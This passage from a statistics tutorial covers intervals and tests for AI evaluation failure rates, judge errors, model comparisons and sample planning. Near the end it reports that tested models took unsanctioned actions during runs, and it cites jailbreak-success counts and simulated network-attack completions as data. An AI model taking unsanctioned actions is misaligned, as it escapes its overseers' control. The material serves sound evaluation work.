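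The result can be much stranger when failures are rare. In the earlier case, the 200 prompts came from 20 templates and all 40 failures fell on one of them. About 98% of resamples of 20 templates include that template at most three times, so the resampled failure rate is nearly always 0%, 2%, 4% or 6%. The percentile interval is 0% to 6%. The lower end must be wrong, because a model that never fails couldn't have produced the 40 failures.

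### The BCa and studentised corrections

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. The bias correction b depends on the share of resamples with a rate below the original estimate, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the failure rate changes. Analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one cluster at a time. With z = −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper, the new percentiles are

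Φ(b + (b + z)/(1 − a(b + z))),

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below v. If a and b are zero, the formula gives the usual 2.5% and 97.5%.

In the running example, about 53% of the cluster resamples have a rate below 2%, and both a and b are about 0.08. The formula gives roughly the 6th and 99.4th percentiles, which moves the interval from 0.7%–3.7% to about 0.9%–4.2%. This is close to the Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 333 (0.96%–4.1%). The correction helps a good deal here, but more than half of the skewness behind a comes from the single prompt with ten failures. More generally, estimates of a and b are noisiest in small, skewed samples, where the correction matters most.

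In Indeed's simulation, BCa made no measurable difference for accuracy. It slightly improved coverage for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. With 200 inputs and five responses, coverage rose from 94.3% to 94.8%. Each increase was within simulation error, but Indeed considers the improvement credible because it appeared at every sample size.

The *studentised* or bootstrap-t interval corrects the standard error in each resample. For every resample the evaluator computes

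t = (resampled rate − original estimate) / standard error within that resample,

and uses the percentiles of t in place of ±1.96. The upper end of the interval is the original estimate minus the 2.5th percentile of t times the original standard error, and the lower end uses the 97.5th percentile. A resample that misses the worst prompts has both a low rate and a small standard error, so its t is strongly negative. This pushes up the upper end of the interval and makes some allowance for original samples that missed such prompts. The method becomes unstable when few prompts have failures. If all the failures are on one prompt, 37% of resamples have no failures and a standard error of zero, and t is undefined.

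Neither correction works when the sample has zero failures, because every resample then has zero failures too. The corrections also can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample, or fix an interval computed by resampling the wrong unit.

### Whether evaluators need the bootstrap

Miller notes that evaluators commonly bootstrap the standard error of an average score, as OpenAI's evaluation software does. He considers this unnecessary without "a complicated sampling scheme or estimator". For an average over many questions, the central limit theorem gives the same answer with one line of arithmetic.

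For simple averages, results from Indeed support Miller's argument that the bootstrap is unnecessary. With 200 inputs and five responses to each, a normal interval based on the average for each input had 94.7% coverage, compared with 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, and the widths were practically the same. While accepting part of Miller's argument, Indeed replies that an unnecessary method can still be appropriate, and strongly recommends the bootstrap to anyone who wants one method for many kinds of metric. A change from one response per input to five, or from accuracy to kappa, may require a new formula, but the bootstrap needs only a new line of code for the metric. For kappa with repeated responses, Indeed knew of no simple extension of the standard formula. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Metrics*, a tutorial for the tidymodels family of statistical software packages, makes the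 same case for the bootstrap on the ground that most performance statistics have no analytical formula.

The bootstrap uses the same procedure for every metric, but its coverage is not correct for every metric. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are true positives with the share of all positives that the system flags. People recommend the bootstrap for metrics of this kind, but its coverage was systematically too low in data sets of up to 100 items. A Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to the nominal level, though the simulated data came from the prior it assumed. Indeed's better results for kappa came from samples of between 100 and 400 inputs, and coverage was lowest in the smallest sample, at 93.9% with five responses per input.

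For a plain failure rate with few failures, a Wilson interval with an effective sample size is more accurate than the normal interval or the percentile bootstrap, which have similar errors. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities that have no standard interval formula, such as the share of all failures that fall on the worst 1% of prompts. Before relying on it, an evaluator can simulate data with a known true value and failures as rare and clustered as the real ones, then count how often the interval contains that value.

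## Errors in the flags themselves

The intervals so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. The 40 failures in the running example are *flags*, responses that the judge marked as failures. Some of them may be harmless, and the judge may have passed some real failures. The Wilson interval of 1.47% to 2.71% therefore describes how often the judge would flag further responses. It describes the true failure rate only if the judge makes no errors, or if its false alarms balance the failures it misses.

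The choice of judge can matter far more than sampling variation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied three automatic scorers to the same 150 attempts to get past models' safeguards. The scorers counted 144, 94 and 4 successes. The Wilson intervals for these counts (91.5% to 98.2%, 54.7% to 70.0% and 1.0% to 6.7%) do not overlap. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, and the scorers may differ in what they count as a success. To find out, someone has to define success and label responses by hand.

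### The Rogan-Gladen correction

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If θ is the true failure rate, the flags consist of detected failures and false alarms:

flag rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

flag rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity,

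and solving for θ gives

θ = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it in an easier form to remember. The evaluator subtracts the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) from the flag rate, then divides by the difference between the true-positive rate (sensitivity) and the false-positive rate.

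In the running example, the flag rate is 2%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the corrected rate is 0.01/0.89, or 1.1%. About 20 of the 40 flags would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed two or three failures. If the specificity is 98%, the corrected rate is zero, because a judge that flags 2% of harmless responses would produce about 40 flags even for a model that never fails. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80%, with specificity at 99%, raises the corrected rate from 1.1% to 1.3%.

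False alarms have such a large effect because nearly all the responses are harmless. For a judge with these error rates, the flag rate is too high on average when the true failure rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a less accurate judge on tests of 1,000 responses. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true failure rate, except near the one rate where the two kinds of error cancel. A larger test makes coverage worse because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

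### Uncertainty about the judge

The correction needs a sensitivity and a specificity, which evaluators usually estimate from responses that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flagged five of 500 responses that people had labelled harmless, and 90 of 100 that they had labelled harmful. The delta method, the straight-line approximation behind the variance-stabilising transforms, gives the variance of the corrected rate as

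[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here f is the flag rate among n responses, Sp and Se are the specificity and sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful labelled responses. Each of the three terms in the square brackets corresponds to a source of uncertainty.

| Source of uncertainty | Term (millionths) | Share of the variance |
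|---|---|---|
| Sampling of the 2,000 responses | 9.8 | 33% |
| Specificity, from 500 harmless responses | 19.4 | 66% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 harmful responses | 0.1 | Under 1% |

The standard error is 0.61%, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.1% to 2.3%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the interval would be 0.4% to 1.8%. With unlimited responses but the same 600 labels, it would be 0.2% to 2.1%. The Wilson interval for five false alarms in 500 is 0.4% to 2.3%, and its upper end is above the flag rate, so the labels are consistent with a model that never fails.

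For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend adding a few imaginary observations to each count before applying the formula, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does, and replacing a negative lower limit with zero. In the running example this gives 0% to 2.3%. They also derive a rule for dividing a labelling budget, which here gives about 15 harmless responses for every harmful one. Dividing the 600 labels that way would narrow the interval by less than 4%, because the original division is already weighted towards harmless responses.

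These figures treat the 2,000 responses as independent. For the population target, a design effect of 6 multiplies the first term by six, and the interval becomes −0.8% to 3.1%. Prompt sampling is then again the largest source of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a bootstrap to account for both clustering and judge error. The study used a classifier to count similar pairs of comments in reviews of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 repetitions, it resampled whole papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions, and applied the correction to the result.

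The correction fails when specificity is estimated from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of recommendations that don't exist in a catalogue, the specificity for one set of films came from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because rescaling zero flags cannot recover the defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge raised no flags, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

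When a judge flags nothing, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the flag rate. Dividing that bound by the judge's sensitivity gives an upper bound on the failure rate. For 2,000 independent responses without a flag, the bound on the failure rate is 0.17% if the judge catches 90% of failures and 0.75% if it catches 20%. The judge in *Catching One in Five* found roughly 20% of known defect patterns.

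### Labelling a random subsample

Evaluators can avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity by having people label a random sample of the responses in the test. The human labels give an unbiased estimate on their own, and the machine labels can make it more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the sample).

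If the judge flags a larger share of the remaining responses than of the sample, the sample probably contained too few failures, and the second term raises the estimate. The tuning parameter λ controls the size of this adjustment. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with intervals that treat machine labels as correct, and those intervals missed the true value in every application. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable λ makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone.

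The next table applies these methods to the running example, using 600 human labels per method. It assumes a true failure rate of 1.1%, the same judge as before, and independent responses.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, 500 harmless and 100 harmful labelled responses | 0.61% |
| Human labels on 600 random responses, judge ignored | 0.43% |
| Same 600 labels, prediction-powered with λ = 1 | 0.57% |
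| Same 600 labels, prediction-powered with the best λ (0.35) | 0.36% |

With these error rates, ignoring the judge gives a more precise estimate than correcting its flags at full weight (λ = 1), because half the flags are false alarms. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven language-model judges they tested was accurate enough for corrected machine labels to have lower variance than the same number of human labels. On AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

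Evaluators can get more precise estimates by choosing which responses to label. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) shows that dividing the data into groups and sampling each separately can make prediction-powered intervals substantially narrower. In the running example, people could label all 40 flagged responses and 560 randomly chosen unflagged ones, which would remove every false alarm and lower the standard error to about 0.26%.

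The judge also missed some failures. About half the time, a sample of 560 unflagged responses would contain none of them, and a normal interval would then put the judge's sensitivity at 100%, with no uncertainty. The exact binomial upper bound for zero failures in 560 is 0.66%, so up to 13 of the 1,960 unflagged responses could still be failures.

### Bayesian classify-and-count

*Classify-and-count* means running a classifier over every response and reporting the share it flags. *Do NOT Classify and Count* (Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Bayesian version that treats the true rate, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate as three unknowns. The human labels give a beta distribution for each. Given these rates, the number of machine flags among the unlabelled responses is binomial, with a probability given by the flag-rate equation above. The posterior combines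 the human labels with the machine flags.

With a uniform prior on the true failure rate and the 600 labels from the Rogan-Gladen example, the 95% credible interval is roughly 0.1% to 2.1%. It can't go below zero, because the prior allows only rates between 0 and 100%. The positive lower end is not evidence that the model fails, since a continuous prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero.

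Saaro and colleagues tested the method on text and image generators. Three language models each wrote 10,000 short stories with a requested sentiment, and people checked 100 stories from each. For one model, people judged 80 of the 100 stories successful, while GPT-5 rated 74.3% of the full set successful. After calibration, GPT-5's ratings of the remaining 9,900 stories added only as much information as 87 to 104 more human labels, depending on the generator. The best image classifier added the equivalent of 270 human labels, and one classifier made the result less certain than the human labels alone. Most of the uncertainty came from imprecise estimates of the classifiers' error rates.

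### Using calibration labels from elsewhere

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. On Chatbot Arena data with about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, nominal 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Prediction-powered inference with the best λ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide, with coverage close to 90%. The judges were weak, which widens Rogan-Gladen intervals most because the method's standard error is divided by *Youden's J*, defined as sensitivity + specificity − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often.

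Lee and colleagues defend the Rogan-Gladen correction because it requires only that the judge's error rates be the same on the labelled responses and the test, even if the share of failures differs. Prediction-powered inference would be biased if its labelled responses had a different failure rate from the test. This matters in safety testing, where a random sample may contain hardly any failures and evaluators often collect harmful examples separately.

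Error rates can differ between models' responses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge biology answers from two smaller models. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (interval 19 to 49). That estimate was further from the truth than the uncorrected gap of 13 points. Prediction-powered inference with labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

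A random sample from the test itself is therefore the safer source of labels if it includes enough failures. An evaluator who has to reuse error rates from another model should at least check them on some of the new model's responses. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J, each with its own interval, and making weaker claims when J is low.

### Asking the same judge again

Evaluators sometimes ask a judge to rate each response several times, hoping its errors will average out. The average flag rate over ten ratings has the same expected value as the rate from one, so averaging doesn't remove any bias. A majority vote can remove it, but only if the errors are independent. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 99%. If it flags every harmless response 1% of the time, a majority of ten ratings will almost never be wrong. But if it always flags the same 1% of harmless responses,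 perhaps because they mention weapons, the vote will be wrong on all of them and specificity will remain at 99%.

Zhang and Martinez (2025) found in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* that real judges are closer to the second case. Seven open models judged whether answers matched a reference answer, with ten ratings per answer and three versions of the prompt. On VerifyBench, which has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between ratings of the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. Ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and by the same formula even unlimited ratings would be equivalent to fewer than two.

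Zhang and Martinez also tried to estimate the judges' error rates from repeated ratings, without human labels. Under a binomial model, agreement between ratings counts as accuracy, so a judge that consistently makes the same mistake looks reliable. Across 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, the binomial model's nominal 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepts) never contained the value computed from human labels. A beta-binomial model, which allows for correlation between a judge's repeated ratings, did much better.

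| Model | Coverage on VerifyBench | Coverage on VerifyBench-Hard | Average width on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 0% | 0% | 4 percentage points |
| Beta-binomial | 90.5% | 57.1% | 53 percentage points |

The better coverage came from very wide intervals, which reflect how little information ten ratings from one judge give about its accuracy. Seven of the nine misses on the harder benchmark occurred where the judge was no better than chance, which violates the model's assumption that the judge always beats chance. Detecting such a judge requires human labels.

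In a simulation with a true rate of 30%, using one rating per item overestimated the rate by about 7 percentage points. Taking the majority of ten ratings per item removed the error when the ratings were independent, but when the correlation between ratings was 0.9, the estimate was still 8 points too high.

The same correlation affects the labels used to calibrate a judge. If the 500 harmless ratings in the Rogan-Gladen example came from 50 responses rated ten times each, they would carry only as much information as 54 to 90 independent ratings at the correlations found on VerifyBench. The corrected failure rate would then have a margin of error of at least 2.4 percentage points, instead of 1.2.

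## Comparing two failure counts and planning the sample

Most decisions depend on a comparison, such as whether a new model fails less often than the one it would replace. The model in the running example, here called A, failed in 40 of 2,000 responses, an estimated failure rate of 2%. Suppose that model B failed in 20 of 2,000, an estimated rate of 1%.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a test

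If all the trials are independent, the Wilson interval is 1.47% to 2.71% for A and 0.65% to 1.54% for B. A standard test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.009, so if the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one in 100 experiments. The two intervals overlap slightly, which many readers wrongly take to mean that the data can't separate the models.

Two normal 95% intervals overlap unless the estimates differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), where SE is the standard error of each rate. The difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller because independent errors partly cancel. With equal standard errors, the thresholds are 3.92 and 2.77 standard errors. If two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

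In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether two confidence intervals overlap came closest to matching a test at the 5% level when both were 84% intervals. This shortcut requires separate samples and similar standard errors. An interval for the difference works more generally and shows how large the difference might be.

### Separate samples

When the models answered different prompts, or only the totals are available, *Newcombe's interval* builds on the Wilson intervals. If l and u are the lower and upper Wilson ends for each model, the interval for the difference d = p̂_A − p̂_B runs from

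d − √((p̂_A − l_A)² + (u_B − p̂_B)²) to d + √((u_A − p̂_A)² + (p̂_B − l_B)²).

The lower end of the interval for the difference corresponds to a low rate for A and a high rate for B, so it uses the distance from A's observed rate down to its lower limit and the distance from B's observed rate up to its upper limit. With 40 failures for A and 20 for B, the interval is 0.25 to 1.79 percentage points.

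Krishnamoorthy and Zhang (2015), in *Approximate and Fiducial Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Two Binomial Proportions*, found that Newcombe's interval had about the same coverage and width as much more complicated methods. With 30 trials per group, the coverage of the nominal 95% normal interval fell as low as 85.5%, even though they excluded cases with fewer than two expected successes or failures in either group. The choice between the two intervals matters less with larger counts. PSI AIMS's *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R* compares 36 responders among 154 patients with 12 among 77. Newcombe's interval for the difference is −3.6 to 17.5 percentage points, and the normal interval is −2.7 to 18.3. PSI AIMS lists four R packages that include Newcombe's method, though Bowyer and colleagues object that it is missing from standard software libraries.

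Two recent results from AISI show how little we can conclude from ten runs per model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

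*Fisher's exact test* takes the nine completions as given and asks how often a random division of them among the 20 runs would favour the newer checkpoint at least this strongly. The probability of exactly six in its ten runs is

C(10, 6) × C(10, 3) / C(20, 9) = 15.0%,

and seven or more adds 3.5%. Doubling the total of 18.5% gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. Newcombe's interval for the difference is −12 to 60 percentage points, so the newer checkpoint could be slightly worse or enormously better.

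Krishnamoorthy and Zhang call Fisher's test too conservative, and Bowyer and colleagues found the same in small samples. The conclusion here doesn't depend on that conservatism, because a *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, still gives 0.22. A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher completion rate. That leaves a 10% chance that the older one does, even though 90% sounds stronger than a p-value of 0.37.

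AISI also found that the newer checkpoint finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint never finished it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there, an exact test that combines the results from both networks gives a p-value of about 0.07. The number of steps completed in each run would probably be more informative than whether the run reached the end.

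### Ratios of rare failures

A ratio is often easier to interpret when failures are rare, because "twice as often" keeps its meaning whether the rates are 2% and 1% or 20 and 10 per million. Its interval is easiest to calculate on the logarithmic scale. The slope of log μ is 1/μ, so by the delta method the logarithm of a Poisson count with mean μ has a variance of about μ/μ², or 1/μ. For counts x and y, the log ratio therefore has

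standard error = √(1/x + 1/y).

For 40 and 20 failures, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.274. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from the log scale means multiplying and dividing the ratio of 2 by 1.71, which gives an interval of 1.17 to 3.4. With a design effect of 6 for both models and no pairing, the standard error grows by √6 and the interval becomes 0.54 to 7.4. The counts then no longer show a clear difference between the models, and are compatible with A failing about half as often as B.

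For more common failures, the evaluator should subtract one over the number of trials from each term under the square root. In the PSI AIMS example, this changes the interval for a ratio of 1.5 from 0.78–2.9 to 0.83–2.7. Laud warns in *Equal-tailed confidence intervals for comparison of rates* that most intervals for ratios and differences divide their errors unevenly between the two ends, and develops corrected versions for binomial and Poisson data. The uneven errors matter most when an evaluator uses only one end, for example to claim that a new model is no worse than the old one.

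The formula can't be used if either count is zero, but the *conditional binomial test* for two Poisson counts can. If the failure rates are equal, each failure belongs to model A with probability T_A/(T_A + T_B), where T is each model's exposure. Given the total number of failures, A's count is then binomial. With equal exposure, the two-sided p-value is 0.03 for six failures against none, 0.06 for five against none, and 0.013 for 40 against 20. In the last case, the evaluator can also compute a Wilson interval for A's share of the 60 failures and convert its endpoints to odds, which gives an interval of 1.18 to 3.40 for the ratio of the failure rates.

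In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The conditional test gives a p-value of 0.003 for this difference, but it ignores the bunching of actions within runs. Fisher's test on the number of affected runs, nine of 43 against one of 35, gives 0.03. Both p-values are doubled one-sided tails. The difference between the models probably isn't due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be if the 19 actions were independent.

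Judge errors also affect ratios and differences differently. If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% for both models, false alarms add nearly the same amount to both flag rates and mostly cancel from the difference. Correcting for these errors changes the difference from 1.0 to 1.1 points. But the judge would flag a model that never fails 1% of the time, which is the same as B's flag rate, so the true ratio could be far above 2.

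### The same prompts for both models

When both models answer the same prompts, the difficult prompts affect both counts, and much of that variation cancels from the difference. Suppose that each model answered 2,000 prompts once, and that 15 prompts defeated both. Then A alone failed on 25 prompts and B alone on five. *McNemar's test* uses only these 30 disagreements, because a prompt with the same result for both models doesn't help to tell them apart. If the failure rates are equal, each disagreement is a coin toss, so

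z = (25 − 5)/√(25 + 5) = 3.65,

with a p-value of 0.0003. If the models had never failed on the same prompt, the disagreements would number 40 and 20, and z would be only 2.58.

*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared versions of this test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact binomial version had a false-positive rate that averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it requires more pairs than necessary. The z version exceeded the nominal 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mid-p version never exceeded 5% and needed only slightly more pairs than the z version, which makes it a good default. In a study of 161 cancer patients, where 16 changed in one direction and six in the other, the exact p-value was 0.053 and the mid-p value was 0.035.

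McNemar's test doesn't suit ten responses per prompt, because it would count disagreements on the same prompt as independent. The evaluator should calculate the difference between the two models' average scores on each prompt instead. Miller gives the standard error of the overall difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompts. If prompts belong to larger clusters, the same clustered formula that applies to one model's scores applies to the differences.

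In the next table, 12 of the 200 prompts have at least one failure, and both models have none on the other 188.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

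The standard errors are 0.77 points for A and 0.40 for B, and the correlation is 0.84. The interval for the difference is 0.06 to 1.94 points with pairing and would be −0.7 to 2.7 without it. Only 12 prompts contribute, so the normal approximation is worth checking. If the models were equally prone to fail, swapping their counts on any prompt would give an equally likely result, and 4.6% of all possible combinations of swaps give a difference at least this large in either direction. This is weak evidence that A is worse on prompts of this kind.

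For the fixed-set target, the interval is 0.4 to 1.6 points. Pairing doesn't change it, because the random variation in one model's responses is independent of the variation in the other's. An evaluator could therefore be confident that B did better on these 200 prompts but much less sure that it would do better on the next 200.

When the two models' scores have equal variances, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction equal to the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third because of an arithmetic error, which also affects the sample sizes. The recommended 969 questions for detecting a three-point difference should be about 730.

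Small paired tests have the same coverage problems as small tests of a single system. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, all the non-Bayesian intervals for paired differences fell well short of their nominal coverage in the smallest data sets. For larger data sets, Indeed uses a paired version of the cluster bootstrap, which keeps both systems' responses to a question together. On 717 biology questions with five runs each, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B by 4.7 points, with an interval of 2.3 to 7.2.

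### How many trials a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Planners usually aim for 80%, and a sample-size calculation works backwards from that. *Cohen's h* measures the gap between two rates on the arcsine scale:

h = 2 arcsin√p_A − 2 arcsin√p_B.

Each term has a variance of about 1/n with n independent responses per model, so the difference has a standard error of √(2/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, h has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

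n = 2 × 2.80²/h² = 15.7/h².

For rates of 2% and 1%, h is 0.0835 and each model needs about 2,250 independent responses. With a design effect of 6, each model needs 13,500 responses, or 1,350 prompts with ten responses each. Telling 2% from 1.5% takes about 10,700 independent responses per model because the gap is smaller. Large gaps between common outcomes require far fewer responses. For example, AISI would have needed about 42 runs per checkpoint to tell a 60% completion rate from 30%.

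Pairing can save most of this cost. Miller's formula for paired tests is

number of prompts = 2.80² × V/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the models' average scores. In the table above, V is 0.0046, so detecting a difference of one point takes about 360 prompts with ten responses each. If different prompts went to each model, the same counts would imply about 1,200 prompts per model. An estimate of V from 12 informative prompts is rough, so a careful planner would add a margin.

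### More prompts or more responses per prompt

With a fixed budget, an evaluator has to choose between new prompts and repeated responses to the old ones. With N prompts and k responses each, the variance for the population target is the binomial p̄(1 − p̄)/(Nk) times the design effect, 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Dividing this by the variance for one response per prompt, p̄(1 − p̄)/N, and taking the square root gives the factor by which repeats change the interval's width:

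√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k).

As k grows, the factor falls toward √ρ but never below it. Adding prompts always narrows the interval further, because its width is proportional to 1/√N.

| ρ | 3 responses | 5 responses | 10 responses | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

At the running example's ρ of 0.56, ten responses per prompt cost ten times as much as one and narrow the interval by only 22%. Collecting the same 2,000 responses from 2,000 different prompts would narrow it by 68%. Indeed suggests three or five runs per input as a starting point, and a pilot when cost is a concern. The formula predicted the widths almost exactly in Indeed's simulation, but ρ was only 0.025 there. At 0.56, most of the money for repeats would be better spent on more prompts.

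New prompts aren't free, however, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a response, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

k = √(c × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With a ρ of 0.56, one response per prompt is best if a prompt costs the same as a response. If a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response, about nine responses per prompt is best.

Repeats also help more in paired comparisons. They reduce only the variation from the randomness of the responses, which makes up a larger share of the total once pairing has removed much of the variation between prompts. For the two models in the table, going from one to ten responses on the same 200 prompts would halve the width of the interval for the difference. The gain is similar in Miller's example with 198 questions, where the same increase lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points,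 or from 12.9 to 6.8 with the slip corrected.

For the fixed-set target, repeats are the only way to gain precision, and the interval's width falls as 1/√k. Repeats are also necessary to find which prompts can ever fail, or when the test is a single elaborate environment that is hard to vary. If a model's answer is a single token, Miller recommends reading the token's probability directly, which removes the randomness of the response without repeats.

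### Many harm categories at once

Safety evaluations often report 20 or more categories of harm. If two models have the same failure rate in every category and the evaluator runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Comparing ten models raises this chance further, because each category then has 45 pairs to test.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 categories needs a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of finding any false difference at or below 5%, even if the categories are related. Each interval becomes 54% wider, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.9 times as many trials. After no failures in n independent trials, the upper bound that holds for all 20 categories at once is 6/n instead of 3/n. *Holm's method* gives the same protection with slightly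 more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

A team that screens for categories to investigate may care more about missed problems than false alarms. The *Benjamini-Hochberg method* suits that purpose because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The team finds the largest j for which the jth smallest p-value is at most j × 0.05/20, then reports the results with the j smallest p-values.

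A claim that requires every test to pass needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose a developer will release a model only if each of 20 categories passes a 5% test showing that its failure rate is below a limit. If one category's true failure rate is above the limit, that category has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the other 19 tests can only make release less likely. Requiring every test to pass reduces power, because a safe model has 20 chances to fail a test. A correction is needed when any one of many results would be enough to support the claim, as when a report highlights the three categories that improved.

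Indeed computed ten intervals for the effect of step-by-step reasoning and treated those that excluded zero as descriptive rather than as formal tests. This is reasonable for exploratory work if the report shows all ten. But a decision to release or withdraw a model should rest on a main comparison chosen before anyone sees the results.

### What to publish

The most useful thing to publish is a file with the number of failures and responses for each prompt and model. Readers can then recompute the interval for either target, measure the design effect and pair the results with those of another model. If the prompts are too dangerous to release, an anonymous identifier and a template label for each are enough for these calculations.

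The label on an interval should include its level, method and target. Arawjo quotes a caption from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that it leaves unclear whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals. Resampling within problems implies the fixed-set target, but few readers would work that out.

*Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* explains its method much more fully. It ran each model three times, used the number of questions, not runs, as the denominator of its Wilson intervals, and warned readers not to compare models by whether their intervals overlap. It is less clear what the intervals are meant to estimate, because the benchmark includes every question from the chosen examinations and treats them as a fixed set, for which Wilson intervals are generally too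 wide.

For the running example, a complete entry could look like this.

| Item | What the evaluator would report |
|---|---|
| Result | 40 failures in 2,000 responses, ten to each of 200 prompts (2.0%) |
| Population target | 0.96% to 4.1%, 95% Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 333 |
| Fixed-set target | 1.6% to 2.4%, 95% normal interval |
| Clusters | 200 prompts, ten with any failure; no shared templates |
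| Judge | 5 false alarms in 500 harmless responses, 90 of 100 harmful ones caught |
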